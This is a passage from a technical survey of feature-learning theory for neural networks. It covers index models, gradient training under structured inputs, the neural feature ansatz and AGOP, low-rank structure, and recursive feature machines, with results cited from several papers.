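The network takes one gradient step on the first layer, rescales each neuron's input to a typical size of 1, and fits the output layer on fresh data. A rough calculation of the first gradient reproduces the threshold. The inputs are about √θ times longer along u, which makes the gradient's component along u longer by the same factor. The correlation between the neuron's input w·x and the hidden feature also rises from about 1/√d to about √(θ/d). Together, these effects give a signal of about √θ·(θ/d)^((p−1)/2). When n is proportional to d, the sampling noise has a roughly constant length, so the signal exceeds the noise when θ is above d^(1−1/p). For z³ − 3z, which has p = 3, and d = 10,000,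 the signal is about 0.0001 without a strong direction and about 3 with θ = 1,000.

In simulations with five examples per input variable, both thresholds matched the point where the error fell. For networks, the theorem proves only that the threshold is sufficient. Ba and colleagues also point out that someone who knew of the strong direction could find it by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of largest variance without using the labels. The network does not perform this step, but it benefits from the same structure.

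### Where plain gradient descent goes wrong

Continued training can fail on the same kind of input. *Gradient-Based Feature Learning under Structured Data* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies a single neuron whose weight vector w keeps length 1, the usual simplification in proofs about information exponents. It proves that for p above 2, the neuron's overlap with u can stay near 1/√d forever, even with unlimited data and when u is the direction of largest variance. With max(0, z) as the activation, this happens when θ is between a constant and about d^((p−2)/(p−1)). For d = 10,000, that upper limit is about 100 when p = 3 and 460 when p = 4.

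The cause is a term in the squared loss, the average of the neuron's squared output. This term is the same for every direction of w if the inputs vary equally in all directions. If they vary more along u, turning w towards u makes the outputs larger and raises the term. Near a random start, this increase outweighs the weak signal from the labels and pushes w away from u. The one-step scheme of Ba and colleagues avoids the problem because its network starts with outputs near zero, where the term is negligible.

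Dividing each neuron's input w·x by its standard deviation over the data removes the penalty. This resembles batch normalisation, a standard technique in deep learning. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that the corrected training finds u, even when the strong direction differs from u. They also consider preconditioning, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. The table applies their formulas to the link z⁴ − 6z² + 3, with d = 10,000 and an overlap of 0.1 between u and the strong direction, and omits constants and logarithms.

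| θ | Examples with normalisation | Examples with preconditioning as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| 10 | 10^18 | 10^16 |
| 100 | 10^14 | 10^10 |
| 1,000 | 10^13 | 10^7 |

These counts are sufficient but not necessary. A strong direction doesn't help if its variance isn't large enough. Without preconditioning, such a direction raises the count, because the uneven variances amplify errors in the estimated gradient.

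Inputs that vary more in some directions than in others cause trouble even for links with a non-zero average slope, which are the easiest. If the inputs have covariance matrix Σ, Stein's lemma gives E[yx] = E[g′]·Σu instead of E[g′]·u, so the first gradient step turns the neurons towards Σu. That is the right direction if u is an eigenvector of Σ, as it was for Ba and colleagues. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (Zhang, Moniri and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that u is random and unrelated to Σ. With many examples per variable, the overlap between the learned direction and u is then the average eigenvalue of Σ divided by the square root of the average squared eigenvalue, which equals 1 only if all the eigenvalues are equal.

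If half the variables have variance 1.5 and half have 0.5, the overlap is 0.89, which is a small loss. If the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, the formula gives only 0.18.

The remedy is again to multiply the gradient by the inverse covariance, which turns the average of yx into the ordinary linear regression estimate of u. KFAC, an optimisation method from 2015, does this for every layer, using the covariance of that layer's inputs and a second matrix on the output side. Its designers derived it to approximate a different method with less computation, not to learn features. Zhang and colleagues prove that one step of a simplified KFAC recovers u exactly in the limit of many examples per variable. In simulations with 200 inputs and 6,000 examples, the direction from ordinary gradient descent got worse as the variances became more unequal, while the one from KFAC remained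 accurate.

They also trained linear networks on a task with 100 inputs, 15 outputs and 8 hidden directions. Several algorithms reduced the training loss but barely learned the hidden subspace, so refitting the output layer on a second task with the same subspace worked badly. KFAC did best on both measures. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, adjusts the step for each weight separately and helped only a little. With batch normalisation, the training loss converged but the network learned the wrong subspace, because batch normalisation approximately equalises the input variances and so changes which weighted sums count as features. A low training loss on uneven inputs is weak evidence that a network has found the hidden subspace.

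### Inputs with a shifted mean

Mean-zero Gaussian inputs are also a special case, and they account for much of the difficulty of learning links with a high information exponent. *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions* (Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel, 2025) adds the same vector α, drawn once from a standard Gaussian, to every input. The hidden feature is then z + μ, where μ = u·α is a single random number, typically about 1 in size. Centring the inputs doesn't undo the shift, because it gives standard Gaussian inputs with the link g(z + μ) instead of g(z), and the link's axis of symmetry no longer coincides with the mean.

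What matters is the average slope of the shifted link, which the table gives for several links.

| Link | Average slope after a shift μ | Value at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| z² − 1 | 2μ | 2 |
| z³ − 3z | 3μ² | 3 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4μ³ | 4 |
| z²·exp(−z²) | −0.043·μ³·exp(−μ²/3) | −0.031 |
| cos(10z) | −10·exp(−50)·sin(10μ) | about 10^(−21) |

The shift makes the first three links easy to learn. For the fourth, statistical-query methods need at least about d² examples without the shift, which is at least about a million for d = 1,000. With a shift of μ = 1, the fourth link's labels have a standard deviation of 0.13, so the average of yx rises above its sampling noise at about 18 examples per variable, or about 18,000 examples for the same d.

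Cornacchia and colleagues prove that, for any link in a broad class, randomly shifting the input mean will with high probability make the link's average slope differ from zero by at least a fixed amount, which is the same for every link in the class. The class must exclude links like cos(10z), whose slopes average to nearly zero wherever the mean lies.

Proving that training works is harder, because the shift in a neuron's input is w·α, which changes as its weights w turn. The algorithm therefore trains on shifted inputs until the neuron has a constant overlap with u, and then on unshifted ones. If the link is known, about d·(log d)² examples are enough for training to succeed with probability just under one half. This is the best possible probability, because half of all random starts point away from u. If a network with max(0, z) activations has to learn the link too, the proof needs about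 d² examples to find u and d³ to make the prediction error small. The paper also shows that two-layer networks learn any function of a few ±1 variables from about d² examples if the inputs are randomly biased.

The algorithm draws both shifted and unshifted inputs, which a practitioner with one fixed data set can't do. But the calculation of the slopes doesn't depend on that, and it shows that a link is hard only if it satisfies an exact relation with the mean of the data. There is no reason to expect this relation in real data unless someone designed the measurements to produce it, as in phase retrieval.

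### Many noisy copies of a few hidden variables

In the examples above, the inputs vary in all d directions. Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, study inputs generated from N hidden variables, far fewer than d. Each hidden variable is +1 or −1, and the label can be any function of them. The d observed variables fall into N clusters, and each observed variable is a noisy copy of its cluster's hidden variable. Genes may behave this way if a few biological programs each control many of them.

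More input variables then make the problem easier. Suppose d = 300, N = 3 and each observed variable agrees with its hidden variable 80% of the time. The average of the 100 variables in a cluster is 0.6 times the hidden variable, with a standard deviation of 0.08, so its sign almost always matches the hidden variable. These averages are linear features, and they determine the label almost perfectly.

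The learner has to discover the clusters, but this takes hardly any more examples as d grows. For N = 1 and a label equal to the hidden variable, the average of yx has a squared length of 0.36d, and its sampling noise has a squared length of 0.64d/n. Their ratio doesn't depend on d, and ten examples give an overlap of 0.92 with the right direction. Cornacchia and Massoulié prove that a two-layer network learns any label function from about (log d)² examples, provided that the total signal grows in proportion to d and no cluster is much weaker than the others. One gradient step turns each neuron towards a random combination of the clusters' mean directions, which gives the 2^N possible settings of the hidden variables different values. The output layer then assigns the right label to each value.

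Instead, the network size grows exponentially with N, to about 2^N neurons. The model also assumes that the hidden variables are independent and the clusters don't overlap.

The proof uses layer-wise training, but the simulations trained both layers together with ordinary minibatch gradient descent. The label was the product of three hidden variables, which is hard to learn from independent inputs. Once d was moderately large, the number of examples needed was essentially constant. The test on real data was to distinguish three types of blood cell by their gene activity, using about 12,000 cells. With 200 genes or more, the curves of accuracy against the number of training cells nearly coincided. This agrees with the theory, but the three types are well separated in the data, so it isn't a demanding test.

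### Training both layers together

*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves a result for training much closer to common practice. The inputs are d independent variables, each +1 or −1, and the label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 when the first two variables differ and −1 when they agree (the XOR problem). A two-layer network with max(0, z) activations learns this label from about d examples, up to powers of log d, while kernels need about d². Minibatch gradient descent on the logistic loss trains both layers at once, and the method does not require knowing which variables determine the label.

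Early in training the network's output is nearly zero, so the neurons hardly affect one another. A neuron with a positive output weight should point along x₁ − x₂ or its opposite, where the label is +1, and one with a negative output weight should point along x₁ + x₂ or its opposite. In a sizable fraction of neurons, the component in the right direction grows exponentially, so it becomes much larger than the other components after only a number of steps proportional to log d.

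Training both layers together helps in the second phase. A neuron's output weight grows in proportion to how well its output correlates with the labels, and its first-layer weights grow in proportion to the size of its output weight. Neurons that have learned the signal therefore grow at an increasing rate and outgrow the others, so a small fraction of them is enough. If the output weights stayed fixed at equal sizes, the irrelevant components could grow about as fast as the useful ones unless the four groups of inputs stayed closely balanced. Bietti and colleagues, who studied a different target, feared that the two layers would instead interfere with each other.

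The theorem still needs small starting weights and a fresh batch of more than d examples at every step, and it covers only one target, which has leap 2. Proofs for other targets have come slowly. According to *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026), existing analyses don't fully describe standard gradient training even for a network of two neurons with activation max(0, z). When the target contains more than one neuron, these analyses either assume that training starts close to the solution or require exponentially many neurons.

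Experiments give some reason to think that the artificial steps in the proofs matter little. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) tests three-layer networks under both layer-wise training and ordinary joint training. It also varies two steps used in the layer-wise proofs, redrawing the later layers' weights between phases and giving each layer its own data, and neither made a marked difference. The target functions in these tests were synthetic, with the kind of hidden structure that the theory assumes.

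### Adversarial changes to the input

Small changes to an input, chosen to do the most damage, can make a trained network's prediction badly wrong. Finding the index space helps because an adversary can also exploit any irrelevant directions that the predictor depends on. If the prediction is w·x, an adversary who can move x by a distance ε can change the prediction by up to ε times the length of w. Suppose the correct w has length 1, but estimation noise adds a perpendicular, irrelevant component of length 2. The largest possible change then rises from ε to about 2.2ε.

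Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, prove that the best predictor under such attacks depends only on the hidden features. Averaging any predictor f over the irrelevant part of the input gives a function h of the hidden features. The squared error of f, averaged over the irrelevant part, is at least the squared error of h, even when an adversary shifts the hidden features. An adversary who moves inputs only within the index space can therefore raise the error of f at least as high as any adversary can raise the error of h.

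This suggests first finding the index space by ordinary training, then training only the output layer against adversarial changes. Once the index space is known, the number of extra examples the second step needs doesn't depend on d. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues combine this method with the algorithms of Damian and of Lee to get complete guarantees. In their experiments, adversarially training all layers at once could fail to find the index space and generalise worse.

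The proof requires the hidden features and the label to be independent of the rest of the input. Gaussian inputs with equal variances satisfy this, and so do inputs with one strong direction if that direction is u. If the strong direction only partly overlaps with u, the irrelevant part of the input carries information about the hidden features and the proof fails. The theorem also measures the adversary's change by its Euclidean length, so it doesn't cover attacks that can change every pixel by a small fixed amount.

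## Do trained deep networks use low-dimensional linear subspaces?

The proofs so far mostly concern two-layer networks and targets designed to depend on a few directions. In experiments on trained deep networks, between one and ten input directions determine almost every prediction of some classifiers, and in many networks the first-layer weights are largest along the directions that affect the output most. But the clearest cases involve small images, tabular data, or inputs that a pretrained network has already turned into useful features.

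### Three kinds of low-dimensional structure

Researchers have reported three findings that sound alike:

- Low-dimensional dependence: the output changes only when the input moves along a few directions, so f(x) is close to g(Ux) for a matrix U with few rows.
- Low-rank weights: the rows of a weight matrix nearly lie in a space of few dimensions.
- Low-rank training dynamics: the difference between the current weights and the initial ones nearly lies in such a space throughout training.

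Only low-dimensional dependence is equivalent to training finding an index model. A low-rank first-layer weight matrix W₁ implies low-dimensional dependence, because the output depends on the input x only through W₁x. If W₁ has rank 5, the output depends on at most five linear features of x. Low-dimensional dependence does not imply that W₁ is low-rank, because later layers can cancel or ignore part of what the first layer computes.

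Low-rank weights in deeper layers do not show that a network depends on only a few dimensions of its input. For example, a network can compute x₁² + … + x_d² by squaring each variable in its first layer and adding the squares in its second. The second weight matrix has rank 1, but the output depends on all d variables.

Low-rank weight changes during training also don't imply that a network depends on only a few input directions, because the initial weights remain. In the one-step scheme of Ba and colleagues, training adds a matrix of rank about 1 to random first-layer weights, and the neurons still respond to every input direction.

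### Measuring which directions the output depends on

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) of a predictor f is the average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ over the data. Under mild conditions, its range is the index space of f, the subspace of inputs that f depends on, so its rank is the dimension of that subspace.

Take f(x) = (x₁ + x₂)², with data at the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The gradient is 2(x₁ + x₂) in both coordinates, so at the three points it equals (2, 2), (2, 2) and (4, 4). Each outer product is a matrix whose four entries are all equal, to 4, 4 and 16, and their average is

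AGOP = [8 8; 8 8],

written row by row. Multiplying this matrix by any vector gives a multiple of (1, 1), so its range is the line through (1, 1). That line is the index space of f.

The AGOP also measures how much f varies along each direction. For a vector v of length 1, vᵀ·AGOP·v is the average squared slope of f along v. In the example it is 16 along (1, 1)/√2 and 0 along (1, −1)/√2. In a trained network this average is seldom exactly zero in any direction, so researchers look at how quickly the AGOP's eigenvalues fall.

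### The neural feature ansatz

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed that training makes the weights of every layer match the AGOP. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. The Gram matrix WᵀW records how strongly the layer responds to each direction, because vᵀWᵀWv is the squared length of Wv. The neural feature ansatz is that, after training,

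WᵀW is proportional to AGOP^s,

where the gradients in the AGOP are taken with respect to h and s is a positive exponent. In the original version s is 1. For the first layer, h is the input x itself, so the ansatz links the weights to the directions on which the whole network depends.

They tested it on 121 tabular classification tasks, using networks with five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. After training, the median correlation between the entries of the two matrices was above 0.85. These tasks had only about 29 input variables on average, far fewer than the image tests. For four tasks on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, the correlations in the first layer were between 0.970 and 0.998. In a smaller network that detected rosy cheeks, the correlation was 0.99 in the first layer and above 0.78 in the next four.

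In 2024 the same researchers published a version in *Science*, titled *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, with evidence from convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformer-based language models.

High correlations don't show that the output depends on few directions. If a network depended equally on all its inputs, both matrices could be multiples of the identity and agree perfectly. Even close agreement with a rank-1 matrix doesn't rule out dependence on many directions. Suppose the AGOP for 100 inputs has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1. Its cosine similarity (the overlap of two matrices, treated as vectors) with the matrix that keeps only the leading direction is 0.995, yet the other 99 directions account for about half of the average squared length of the gradient.

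Changing the inputs gives better evidence. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ranked the pixels of CelebA images by the diagonal of the first layer's Gram matrix and kept the top 2% (553 of 27,648 values). New networks trained on only these pixels were consistently more accurate than networks trained on whole images. Each pixel is a linear feature, so a few hundred linear features were enough for these tasks. That is a large reduction, but still many more than the two or three directions in most theorems.

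Networks sometimes learned the wrong features. A network that detected lipstick was 90.8% accurate, but its first-layer weights were concentrated on the eyes. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues replaced everyone's lips with those of one person, accuracy fell by only 3.7%. Replacing the eyes, in the region highlighted by the AGOP, lowered it by 27.2%, to slightly above chance.

In another test, they put a small star in the corner of each image, gold for trucks and black for planes, and the network learned to rely on the star alone. In a version with white and black stars and only 500 planes and 53 trucks to train on, a network fitted nearly all its training images while its test accuracy stayed near 80%. With further training, the first-layer weights shifted to the star and test accuracy rose to 99.4%. This is an example of grokking, and it fits the account that grokking happens when a network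 finds a direction late in training.

### Why the weights come to match the AGOP

Part of the match follows from the chain rule. Let g_i be the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's output Wh, for example i. The gradient with respect to h is then Wᵀg_i, so

AGOP = WᵀKW,

where K is the average of g_ig_iᵀ. If K were the identity, the ansatz would hold exactly with s = 1. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Gradient descent induces alignment between weights and the empirical NTK*, found that K is far from the identity in trained networks, so the match depends on how W lines up with K. They trained a network on the target x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁ with Gaussian inputs. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and the AGOP was 0.93. When they replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, it fell to 0.53.

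Gradient descent produces this alignment because each example changes W by a multiple of g_ihᵀ. The changes are therefore largest in the combinations of neurons to which the output is most sensitive, which also have large eigenvalues in K. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (2024), the journal version, proves that the early changes in the two matrices align with high probability in specific high-dimensional settings.

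Large random starting weights can hide the alignment, because in a wide layer their Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity. Beaglehole and colleagues found that alignment for the full weights could depend heavily on the size of the starting weights, while alignment for the change in weights stayed high. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had also subtracted the starting weights in their tabular tests, so their median of 0.85 is for the change in weights, not the full weights.

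A different relation must hold exactly if training with weight decay reaches a point where the gradient is zero. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, obtain it by setting the gradient for W to zero and multiplying by Wᵀ:

WᵀW = −(1/(nλ))·(∇ℓ₁h₁ᵀ + … + ∇ℓ_nh_nᵀ),

where λ is the strength of the weight decay, h_i is the layer's input for example i, and ∇ℓ_i is the gradient of the loss on that example with respect to h_i. In fully connected networks trained to convergence on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, this formula generally matched the weights better than the AGOP did. For most of training it matched them poorly, so it can't explain how the features develop.

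The formula helps explain why the AGOP usually works. For kernel predictors based on inner products, the formula and the AGOP are both sums of the same terms over pairs of training examples. They differ only in how they weight the pairs, and both give more weight to pairs of more similar examples.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also built a case where the AGOP fails to match the Gram matrix. The target is 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and all but about one in 100,000 inputs are (1, 1, 0, 0). There the gradient is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0), so the AGOP points almost entirely along x₁ + x₂. To fit the rare inputs, the network must still represent x₃x₄, whose coefficient is 50 times larger, and most of the first-layer weight goes to x₃ and x₄. After training, the cosine similarity between the Gram matrix and the AGOP was below 0.07, compared with 0.994 for the exact formula. For typical inputs, the AGOP was a better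 guide than the Gram matrix to what the output depended on.

### Depth, nonlinearity and a planted target

Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2026) prove in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that the ansatz holds with exponent s = 1/L for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by L weight matrices with no activation between them. A linear network's gradient is the same at every input, so with two layers AGOP = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁. If the starting weights are balanced, meaning that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps them balanced, and substituting gives AGOP = (W₁ᵀW₁)². Each further layer adds one to the power. If the starting weights are not balanced, weight decay makes the error in the ansatz shrink exponentially with training time.

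The exponent makes the weights look less low-dimensional than the function the network computes. If a five-layer linear network has an average squared slope of 1 along one direction and 0.01 along another, the corresponding eigenvalues of W₁ᵀW₁ are 1 and 0.01^(1/5), or about 0.4. A direction that barely affects the output can therefore have substantial weights.

The function max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) is a simple counterexample for nonlinear networks. It needs two neurons, one along each axis, so W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity. If the inputs fall equally often in the four quadrants, the AGOP is ¼·[2 1; 1 2]. Its eigenvalues, 3/4 and 1/4, differ, so no positive power of it is proportional to the identity. Tansley and colleagues point out that a wider network could restore the proportionality by adding a third neuron that has no effect on the output.

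The counterexample also shows that the Pearson correlation, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues used in their measurements, can be exactly 1 when the ansatz is false. This correlation doesn't change when one adds the same number to every entry of a matrix, and here the AGOP is, up to scale, the Gram matrix with a constant added to every entry.

Tansley and colleagues also show that matching the AGOP of the target is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting well. Adding a large constant to a perfect predictor ruins its predictions but leaves every gradient unchanged. Conversely, if the target is 0.1·cos(100x₁) + x₂, with x₁ uniform between −π and π, the predictor x₂ is never off by more than 0.1. Yet the target's average squared slope is 50 along x₁ and 1 along x₂, while the predictor's is 0 along x₁ and 1 along x₂. The two differ because the AGOP measures how steep a function is in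 each direction, and a tiny ripple is steep if it oscillates rapidly.

They then tested whether ordinary nonlinear networks recover a planted index space. The target was a sum of max(0, z) functions of five linear features of 20 input variables. The networks had two to five layers, with 64 neurons per hidden layer, and were trained with weight decay. At every depth, the singular values of the first-layer Gram matrix followed the low-rank pattern of the target's AGOP, and did so more closely with 8,192 examples than with 2,048. Singular values show only how many directions the weights favour, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the networks found the right five. It is still evidence that the first layer can adapt to a planted low-dimensional target without layer-wise training, in networks of up to five layers.

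### Swapping the rest of the input

A more direct test of low-dimensional dependence is to change everything about an input except its projection onto a few directions. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, used this test to study simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to use only the simplest features that fit the labels. They define a low-dimensional version of this bias by three conditions:

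1. There is a projection P onto a few directions.
2. The output hardly changes when the part of the input outside those directions comes from a different example.
3. A new model can still predict the label well from the part outside those directions.

The third condition distinguishes simplicity bias from learning an index model. If the label depends only on the input's projection onto the index space, and the rest of the input is independent of that projection, then the rest has no information about the label, and a network that ignores it is not discarding useful features.

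The networks had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and took as input 2,048 features from ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. Morwani and colleagues took P from the leading singular directions of the first-layer weights, whose effective rank dropped sharply late in training. They then mixed pairs of examples by adding the projection of one to the remainder of the other, and checked which example's label the network predicted.

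| Data set | Directions kept | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Mixed inputs, label of the kept part | Mixed inputs, label of the swapped part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% |
| MNIST digits joined to CIFAR images | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% |

On Imagenette, a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes, ten of 2,048 directions preserved nearly all the accuracy, and the other 2,038 alone gave accuracy no better than guessing. The network does still depend on those 2,038 directions, because swapping the components along them changed the output values by 25% to 39% of their size, though this seldom changed the predicted class.

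A network can depend mainly on a few directions of its input even when its weights are not low-rank. When Morwani and colleagues started networks in the kernel regime, the first-layer weights kept a high rank throughout training. They therefore searched for a projection of the inputs that would keep the frozen network's predictions correct while making its output on the rest of each input uninformative. On two-class Imagenette, one direction gave 90.1% accuracy, compared with 92.8% on the full inputs. On ten classes, 15 directions gave 68.3%, compared with 80.0%.

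Their theorem explains why a network might ignore useful information. Suppose the coordinates are independent given the label, and one coordinate separates the two classes with a flat boundary while the others separate them only with curved boundaries. In the infinite-width limit that Chizat and Bach studied, if training converges, the classifier uses only the coordinate with the flat boundary, no matter how many others there are.

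Relying on the simple coordinate makes the classifier easier to fool. In the kernel-regime example, that coordinate is +7 for one class and −7 for the other. Each remaining coordinate is +1 or −1 at random in the first class and 0 in the second. With a million coordinates, the classes are about 1,000 apart in the remaining coordinates, so a classifier that used them could place its boundary about 500 from every example. The trained classifier changes its answer when the simple coordinate moves by less than 14, provided that the number of coordinates is large enough for the theorem to apply.

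Morwani and colleagues reduced the problem by training a second network on the part of the input that the first one ignored. For two-class Imagenette, two independently trained networks shared 96% of the mistakes made by the more accurate one. Training the second network on the ignored part lowered the share to 79%. Averaging the outputs of these two networks also made predictions more robust to random noise in the features.

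Depending on few directions can therefore make a network rely on a cue that happens to be easy, like the stars in the corners of the images. The test on ResNet features also gives little evidence about whether networks depend on few directions in pixel space, because ten linear features of ResNet's output are complicated nonlinear functions of the original photograph.

### Low-rank weights and low-rank training

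Researchers use "low-rank" for several other structures. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes weights, gradients, activations (the outputs of a layer) and adapters. Adapters are small matrices that engineers add to a trained model to adjust it to a new task. They have low rank by design, so their success doesn't show that training finds a low-dimensional structure on its own.

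For the other three, low rank can emerge from training. Balzano and colleagues plot the singular values of the change from the initial weights in the second-to-last layer of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. In each, only a small share of them grew noticeably. They note that earlier work found more low-rank structure in deeper layers than in shallow ones. The evidence is therefore strongest in the layers that are least informative about linear features of the input. The mathematical theory is almost entirely limited to deep linear networks.

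Classifiers also develop low-dimensional activations. Late in training, the final layers often map all the examples of a class to nearly the same vector, which is called neural collapse. With ten classes, the activations then lie near a subspace of at most ten dimensions. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*, found that in networks with small starting weights, the weight matrices cause most of this collapse, rather than the activation functions. Even when collapse is complete, the class can depend on the pixels in an arbitrarily complicated way.

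Low-rank training dynamics have a simple cause in networks with few outputs. If the first-layer weights start small and the activation function is smooth, the function's slope is almost the same for every neuron and example. The first gradient is then close to that of a linear network, which has rank at most K, the number of outputs. This argument fails for max(0, z), whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero however small the weights are.

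*Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations* (Xu, Yaras and colleagues, 2026) shows that the first-layer weights move mostly within a subspace of 2K dimensions during training, where K is the number of classes. The initial weights and the first gradient determine this subspace. With 32 inputs and four classes, it has 8 dimensions. A theorem limits how far each training step can move the weights outside the subspace, assuming two layers, a frozen output layer, squared loss, and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. In simulations with deeper networks, cross-entropy loss and correlated inputs, most of the movement stayed inside the subspace, though less of it did with the optimisers Adam and Muon.

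Xu and colleagues then used this observation to test for low-dimensional dependence. They trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, and compared a full network with one that first multiplies the image by a matrix with 20 rows, so that its output depends on at most 20 linear features. When the 20 rows started in the predicted subspace, the smaller network matched the full one's test loss and accuracy almost exactly, with about 40,000 weights instead of 1.2 million. When they started in a random subspace, training ended at a noticeably worse solution. Twenty linear features of the pixels are therefore enough to match a fully connected network on this task, although the full network may also use others.

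A second test, on CIFAR-10, replaced the fully connected layers at the top of VGG-16, a convolutional network, with layers that use a small number of linear features. When all the layers were trained, the version with 20 features was about as accurate as the original. When the convolutional layers were frozen, it was 5% to 10% less accurate, and using 40 features noticeably narrowed the gap. The linear features are weighted sums of the convolutional layers' outputs, so training those layers can move more of the relevant information into a few directions.

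## How much of deep networks' advantage do linear features explain?

On tabular data, a method that can learn only linear features matches or beats neural networks. On images, linear features of the pixels explain much less of deep networks' advantage. Fully connected networks that learn these features can do worse than kernels with fixed features, and much of the structure that makes images learnable is nonlinear in the pixels. Deep networks may still use linear features in every layer, but after the first layer these are features of earlier layers' outputs.

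### A kernel method that learns only linear features

The neural feature ansatz links a network's weights to the AGOP, which any predictor with gradients has. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used this to build the recursive feature machine (RFM), which learns features without a network:

1. Set a d-by-d matrix M to the identity.
2. Fit a kernel predictor with the similarity K(x, x′) = exp(−γD), where γ is a constant and D² = (x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′).
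3. Compute the AGOP of the fitted predictor over the training inputs, and make it the new M.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a few rounds.

In the first round, D is the ordinary distance, and the method is kernel regression with the Laplace kernel, which treats all directions alike. Later rounds stretch the inputs along the directions in which the predictor varies. Suppose d = 100, the target depends only on u·x, and M ends up with eigenvalue 1 along u and 0.01 along every other direction. For two independent standard Gaussian inputs, the expected squared difference along any direction is 2. The direction u therefore contributes 2 of the expected 200 in D² in the first round, and 2 of about 4 after M has changed. The d^q bound for kernels no longer applies, because it assumes a kernel that treats all directions alike.

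D is also the Euclidean distance between M^(1/2)x and M^(1/2)x′, so an RFM is a fixed kernel method applied to linear features of the input. If the RFM predicts as well as a network, linear features are enough to match the network on that task.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared the recursive feature machine with other methods on 121 tabular classification tasks. In an earlier comparison of 179 methods on the same tasks, the random forest performed best.

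| Method | Average accuracy | Tasks with at least 95% of the best method's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| Laplace kernel, fixed features | 83.8% | 74.4% |
| Kernel of a very wide network, fixed features | 82.7% | 68.6% |
| Random forest | 82.0% | 68.6% |
| Neural network | 79.4% | 53.7% |

The RFM beat the network by 6 points, and the Laplace kernel beat it by 4.4 points without learning any features. The network therefore had no advantage on this benchmark for linear features to explain. Learning linear features did add 1.6 points to a good kernel method, and the gains were generally larger on larger data sets.

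The RFM also generally outperformed stronger competitors on a second tabular benchmark, which included two transformers, a residual network and two kinds of boosted decision trees. It used 3,600 hours of computing, compared with 20,000 for the other methods. Beaglehole and coauthors have since developed a successor for tabular data, xRFM.

RFMs also learn features similar to those of neural networks. On 12 tasks with celebrity photographs, the leading eigenvector of M had a correlation above 0.99 with that of the first-layer Gram matrix of a trained network. Grokking can also happen without gradient descent. On the images of planes and trucks with a star in the corner, an RFM classified every training image correctly from the first round, while its test accuracy rose from 55.8% to 100% over later rounds.

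Tabular data may be the easiest case for linear features. The 121 tasks have few input variables, and a column in a table usually has the same meaning in every row, unlike a pixel, whose meaning changes from image to image. Radhakrishnan and colleagues point out that an RFM copies only the first layer of a network and leave open which data require the features of deeper layers.

### Finding the directions before predicting well

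An RFM computes its first M from a predictor whose kernel is not adapted to the hidden directions and which may predict badly. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, explain why this M can still reveal those directions. They study inputs with d independent coordinates, each +1 or −1, a target that is a polynomial of r linear features, and a kernel that depends only on x·x′.

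Zhu and colleagues prove that with between d^p and d^(p+1) examples, when the kernel fit captures only the part of the target of degree at most p, the fit's average gradient outer product (AGOP) is close to the AGOP of that low-degree part. If the gradients of the low-degree part span the index space, the r leading eigenvectors of the fit's AGOP recover that space as d grows.

One of their test targets is

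f(x) = z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24, with z = u·x.

The two terms each have a variance of about 1. With d = 100 and 1,000 examples (d^1.5), the theory implies that the kernel learns the first term and misses the second, leaving about half of the variance unexplained. But the gradient of the first term is u at every input, so the AGOP is close to uuᵀ. The original kernel would need about 4 million examples to learn the second term, whereas a learner given u only has to fit a curve.

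The other target, z₁z₂ + ½(z₁² − 1)(z₂² − 1), has two hidden directions. Within the index space, the gradient of z₁z₂ is (z₂, z₁). The average outer product of this gradient is the identity, so the network learns both directions from somewhat more than d² examples.

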